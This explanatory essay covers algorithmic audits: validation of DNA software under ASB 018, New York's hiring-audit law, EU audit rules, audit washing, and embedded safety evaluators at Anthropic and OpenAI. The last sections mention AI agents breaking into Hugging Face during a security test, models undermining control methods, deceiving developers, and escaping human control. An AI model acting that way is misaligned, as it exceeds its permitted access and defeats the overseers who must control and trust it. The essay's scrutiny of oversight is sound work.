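Before using the software in criminal cases, a laboratory has to test it on samples whose contributors it knows. These tests, which Jin and colleagues treat as audits, should establish which kinds of sample the software can handle reliably. In 2020 a standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a list of requirements for such tests. Jin and colleagues compared it with five reports from four laboratories on STRmix, one of the two leading programs. They judged that all five reports could count as compliant but consistently fell short of the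 standard's aims.

The standard's wording made this possible:

| What the standard asks of laboratories | What a laboratory could do and still comply |
|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Report results without first saying what would be acceptable |
| "Consider" the effect of misjudging the number of contributors | Discuss it without measuring how often it leads to wrong results |
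| Perform "sufficient" studies | Test precision on a single four-person sample, as one laboratory did |
| Determine the system's "limitations", a term it does not define | Set no limit on the kinds of sample it will analyse |

The second gap, which may be the most serious, is that laboratories can test the software separately from the analyst's choices, because the standard covers them in different requirements. Two of the four laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst working on a real crime would not know. Their tests therefore measured the model but left out the analyst's estimate, an important part of the deployed system. When New York City's laboratory tested a later version using analysts' own estimates, the analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples. In several of those cases, the software wrongly indicated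 that a real contributor had not contributed.

The reports also tended not to call errors failures. One described results that wrongly implicated someone as "not a failure of STRmix". In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of non-contributors and missed up to 16% of real contributors. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but had not said what error rates would be unacceptable. None of the five reports ruled out using the software on any kind of sample because of the errors it described. Some said that a trained analyst would notice such errors, but did not test this.

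Jin and colleagues deliberately read each requirement as loosely as the wording allowed, so their study is good evidence of what the standard permits. It doesn't show that an official inspector would have accepted all five reports. It also doesn't show that the standard made laboratories careless, because three of the reports were older than the standard and only Maryland's, from 2024, claimed to comply with it.

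Courts rely on both the tests and the standard. A judge may hold a hearing to decide whether the software's results are reliable enough for a jury to hear. In federal courts, one factor is whether standards govern the method. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court counted a program's compliance with such standards in favour of admitting its results. In *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the limits the laboratory's own tests had established. If a laboratory sets no limits, the defence cannot make that argument, but the laboratory can still tell the judge that it met the standard.

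### Yearly audits in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires more of audited companies than New York's law does. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks its service creates, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is either of the last two, the auditor must recommend changes. The company then has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't and what it will do instead, whereas an employer in New York doesn't have to explain even a very low impact ratio.

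Groves and colleagues noted that management consultancies were offering audits under the Act, although none was then doing bias audits under New York's law. Large firms have enough staff to examine a company the size of Google, while a small specialist might not. But the platform chooses and pays its auditor, and a large firm may hope to sell it other services later. The Act limits this conflict by barring firms from auditing a platform if they have sold it related services in the previous 12 months.

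Auditors may also lack the relevant expertise. A firm used to checking accounts may be good at confirming that a platform followed its procedures, but that doesn't establish whether the platform's feed shows harmful videos to children. The Act requires measures against such risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Unless the auditor and the platform turn these words into something measurable, the audit could have the same weakness as the DNA reports, which included no criteria for failure.

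The EU's AI Act classes hiring tools as a "high-risk" use of AI. Its requirements for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. The developer of a hiring tool will normally carry out the required conformity assessment itself, so the Act will not guarantee an independent audit. Developers that follow official technical standards will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, so the wording of those standards will matter as much as the wording of ASB 018 does in court.

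### Audit washing and the case for a weak law

Audit washing, or using a weak audit to make an inadequate system look respectable, can happen without anyone lying. A company could comply with Local Law 144 and let readers wrongly conclude that the audit had proved its software unbiased. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not appear to include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. News outlets added to the confusion by reporting that the law made companies prove their software "isn't sexist or racist".

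Supporters of the law can reply that a first attempt is bound to be flawed. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues called it "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. One interviewee said the law had led clients to write down what AI they used and encouraged their staff to discuss it. It also gave researchers 116 audits to criticise, few of which would otherwise have become public. Their criticisms led to practical proposals, such as making employers send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones.

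Opponents worry that a weak law takes the place of a stronger one, because politicians can say they have dealt with the problem and companies that have paid for compliance will resist paying for more. Civil society groups disagreed about whether the city should revise Local Law 144 or scrap it. Nobody can say what the city would have done without the law, so the evidence doesn't settle this argument.

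The harm a weak requirement does also depends on who relies on it. Few job applicants in New York see an audit, so few can be falsely reassured by one, and the main harm is wasted effort. A judge who assumes evidence is reliable because it complies with a vague standard for DNA software may help send the wrong person to prison. Without the standard, the judge might have looked more closely at the laboratory's tests. So a weak requirement is easier to defend for hiring tools than for DNA software, as long as the city improves it.

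The most useful improvement in New York might be to require every large employer to file a short declaration each year stating whether it uses software to score or select candidates and, if it believes the law does not apply, why. Researchers could then count the employers that claim an exemption, and DCWP could check a sample of the claims. An employer could still misdescribe how it uses a tool, but it would have to do so in writing to an agency that can ask for proof.

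## When audits lead to consequences

New York's hiring law sets no penalty for a bad audit result. Journalists and campaigners with no official role in checking a system have often brought about more change. Birhane and colleagues looked for changes that followed audits by academics, journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultancies. They judged that journalists' audits had the greatest effect, and that campaign groups often secured changes by going to court.

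### What followed different audits

These are some of their examples:

| Investigator | Target | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ProPublica and The Markup, news organisations | Facebook's targeting of housing ads | A settlement with the US Justice Department that made Facebook stop using one targeting tool for those ads |
| Foxglove, a British legal nonprofit | Software the UK Home Office used to sort visa applications | The Home Office stopped using it |
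| American Civil Liberties Union | Idaho's algorithm for setting disability benefits | A court injunction against the cuts it produced |
| Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data regulator | TikTok's use of children's data | A fine of £12.7 million |
| Financial Times | A Microsoft dataset of celebrities' faces | Microsoft withdrew the dataset |

The effects of academic audits were often unclear. Only 14% of the abstracts of academic audits of products, models or algorithms mentioned accountability, and the papers rarely included a demand for a specific change. The effects of consultancies' audits were even harder to trace because clients keep much of the work private. After the consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, the company said it would stop using facial analysis. But HireVue had excluded facial analysis from the audit, and a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission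 before the announcement, so the complaint is the more likely cause.

Birhane and colleagues concluded that audits have more effect when auditors name a specific target and specify what that target should do. They also found that an audit's goals, scope and publicity could matter more than its timing or whether the auditor worked inside or outside the company. Internal auditors may see a problem early and still fail to persuade their managers to fix it.

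These conclusions are plausible, but the survey can't show how often audits succeed. It examined only two news organisations in detail, both prominent, and counted even press coverage as an effect. It also didn't compare the successful audits with similar ones that changed nothing. In Idaho the campaigners had a lawsuit as well as an analysis, so nobody can tell how much the analysis achieved by itself.

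### Named and unnamed companies

Raji and Buolamwini came closer to a test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). *Gender Shades* had named three companies whose software often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. In August 2018 the researchers tested those companies' products again on the same photographs, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

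| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had improved, while Amazon's product was almost as inaccurate as the worst products in the first audit. According to Geiger and colleagues, none of the named companies disputed the findings, and Microsoft and IBM publicly promised to improve. The audit therefore probably at least sped up the improvements.

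But the comparison doesn't prove that naming companies made them improve. Nobody knows how accurate Amazon's and Kairos's products were at the time of the first audit, so they may have been improving too. The researchers also didn't choose at random which companies to name, and only two were unnamed. Since the follow-up used the same photographs, the companies could have prepared for them, although a later retest also found no significant gaps. The researchers who ran the retest called accuracy a "low bar not to be caught tripping over", because police can misuse accurate software.

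A better experiment would test ten companies, publish the results for five chosen at random, and send the other five their results privately. If publicity had no effect, the five named companies would have a 1 in 252 chance of being the five that improved most. The auditor could publish the remaining results a year later, though the public would not know about serious faults in the meantime.

Companies may also repair only what an audit names, as the later finding about Facebook's college ads suggests.

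### Four tests of independence

An auditor who names a company and demands changes may lose that company's business or cooperation. An auditor's independence depends partly on who pays, who sets the scope, who controls access and who may publish. HireVue's audit did badly on these criteria, because the company paid for it, restricted its scope and made readers sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Even an unpaid auditor may not be independent if they rely on data from the company they are auditing, because they could lose access to it.

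*Who Audits the Auditors?*, the 2022 field survey, drew on responses from 152 people who worked on audits or related subjects and on ten interviews. It recommended laws requiring independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings so that other experts could review them, and formal evaluation of auditors, possibly with accreditation. Accreditation could keep out incompetent auditors, but a company could still choose the accredited auditor it expected to be most lenient.

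### METR at Anthropic

In late 2026 two leading AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most capable AI models. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors.

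EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and offices. They have roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams, according to Dmytro Syzov's 2026 report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require the removal of information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and model designs. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

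METR took no payment for its first large assessment with close access, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal records. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

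METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader category than those in its October announcement. The work began in August, so the parties may have agreed on its terms before the announcement. Future reports will show whether the narrower October rule makes a difference.

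Anthropic had even more formal power over an earlier review but didn't use it. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under terms that let the company veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But these reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report. The team that spent eleven weeks at the company saw far more, including far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. An auditor with greater access can therefore learn more but have to withhold more of the evidence from readers.

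METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public despite this access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access too. On 16 November the company announced its first agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements are with METR, Apollo Research (an AI safety organisation), Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). Many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't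 be enough* (2026).

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail:

- Payment: Transluce takes no money, but OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace.
- Scope: for six weeks, Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.
- Access: OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request to see more. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
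- Publication: Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Transluce says that this access is not comparable to an employee's. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access and redactions. So at least one body with some authority over the company will see the evidence, but that committee is part of OpenAI's own governing structure.

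A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo explains in its public thread on the agreement that OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but could also hold back a true account that only one employee can give. Apollo may still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

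The scope varies too. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers to help them improve safety, which makes its role closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

OpenAI had already published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that these included time for the company to fix problems before findings were published. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. It is harder to justify when an assessor finds that managers ignored a warning, because the public may need to know while the company is still deciding what to do.

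### Access and dependence

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo says this is too late, because a dangerous model could already have caused harm inside the company, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Safety also depends heavily on procedures that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether staff monitor every use and what they do after an alarm.

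Apollo cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The incident arose well before the stage at which outsiders usually test a model, so Apollo is right that final testing could not have caught it. But embedded evaluators might not have caught it either, since OpenAI's own employees had more access than any outside evaluator and did not prevent it. Apollo also had an interest in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

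The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious weakness in Transluce's agreement if the worst risks arise in unreleased models. If Transluce found that such a model deceives its developers, it could tell the board committee but could not publish the result.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly answers no. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

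Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal powers and the bank can't dismiss them, while METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. Money is a smaller worry, since METR wasn't paid, but METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and free use of models. An evaluator known for embarrassing companies might find it hard to get access to the next one.

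Gyges goes too far in denying that METR is any check at all. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold and disclosed how much evidence the company had removed. A captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do either. But neither act seriously threatened Anthropic's business, so it remains unclear what would happen if METR found a reason to delay a profitable model.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can audit such risks yet. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that more people can work out what the standards should be. On this view, METR's redactions are a greater loss than redactions in an accounting audit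 would be, because accountants already share rules that readers can rely on.

A law could address evaluators' dependence on AI companies without making every secret public. It could let a regulator with the power to compel changes choose the evaluators, pay them from a levy on the companies, and receive their unredacted reports. The companies could then no longer end an inconvenient assessment.

### When the goal is already fixed

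Even an auditor with a secure income and full access may be asked the wrong question. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit may certify an unfair policy if it begins after an institution has chosen the system's goal. In what they call "bias laundering", a political choice becomes a technical target, auditors check the system against that target, and the choice then appears to have passed an independent test. They don't suggest that the auditors intend this.

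The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, warned in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023) that relying on audits could strengthen the industry's power and divert attention from more fundamental reforms.

England's school grades in 2020 show why the goal matters. The pandemic had stopped exams, so the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set A-level grades. The algorithm kept national results close to earlier years', partly by using each school's past performance. An excellent student at a school with a poor record could therefore get a lower grade than their work deserved. An auditor who checked only whether national results matched earlier years would have missed this injustice. Birhane and colleagues list the government's reversal among the results of Foxglove's work, although students' protests also put pressure on ministers.

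An audit can examine a system's goal, as the study of the US health algorithm did. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who chose the goal, record what would happen without automation, and count the burdens that the system shifts onto other people. Suppose fraud-detection software saves a benefits office 10,000 hours of work a year, but 4,000 wrongly flagged claimants each spend five hours proving that their claims are honest. Together, the claimants lose 20,000 hours, twice what the office saves.

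Ragnedda and Ruiu would add these questions to existing assessments rather than create a new regulator. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework already has organisations decide whether an AI system is appropriate at all. The EU's AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's rights, but only encourages them to involve those people "where appropriate". Ragnedda and Ruiu would require this involvement for important public uses. They also want public bodies' contracts with vendors to guarantee independent testing and access to incident reports.

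This answers much of the criticism, but it depends on who sets the audit's scope. A company that commissions an audit can leave its goal out of the contract, as pymetrics did when it had its auditors agree not to question its measure of fairness. Auditors also have no special authority to decide what a welfare office or an exam regulator should aim for. They can show the drawbacks of each option and who would bear them, and leave elected representatives to choose. The results are useful only if representatives receive them before they buy the system, because it is harder to cancel a contract than to refuse to sign one.

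### Disputes that audits leave open

Geiger and colleagues studied four controversies and found that audits had settled none of them. They compare the problem to a coin toss. A statistician can test whether the coin is fair, and an investigator can check whether someone is cheating with it, but neither can say whether a coin toss is a fair way to make the decision.

They argue that such audits can still succeed by helping the public understand what it disagrees about. *Gender Shades*, for example, made many people aware of face analysis, and Buolamwini later testified to Congress about it. ProPublica's audit of COMPAS drew attention to the conflict between measures of fairness.

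Public understanding is a real benefit, but it is too easy a test of success, because any audit that starts an argument would pass, even a misleading one. Geiger and colleagues suggest that HireVue's restricted audit could count as an early effort to build interest in accountability. That is generous, since it was critics who explained what the company had left out. More convincing evidence of success would be that people learned something they could use, such as which groups the software misjudged or what trade-offs a different goal would involve.

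The public has had to debate ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunshots in cities, without the knowledge a full audit could provide. Critics suspected that it mistook ordinary noises for gunfire and sent police into neighbourhoods unnecessarily. Geiger and colleagues report that the company resisted a full audit and that an outside one would have been dangerous and impractical, presumably because someone would have had to fire guns in the street. Residents could still debate whether they wanted microphones in their neighbourhoods. But a city council deciding whether to keep the system would also need to know how often it sends armed officers to false alarms, and only the company and the police have the records to work that out.
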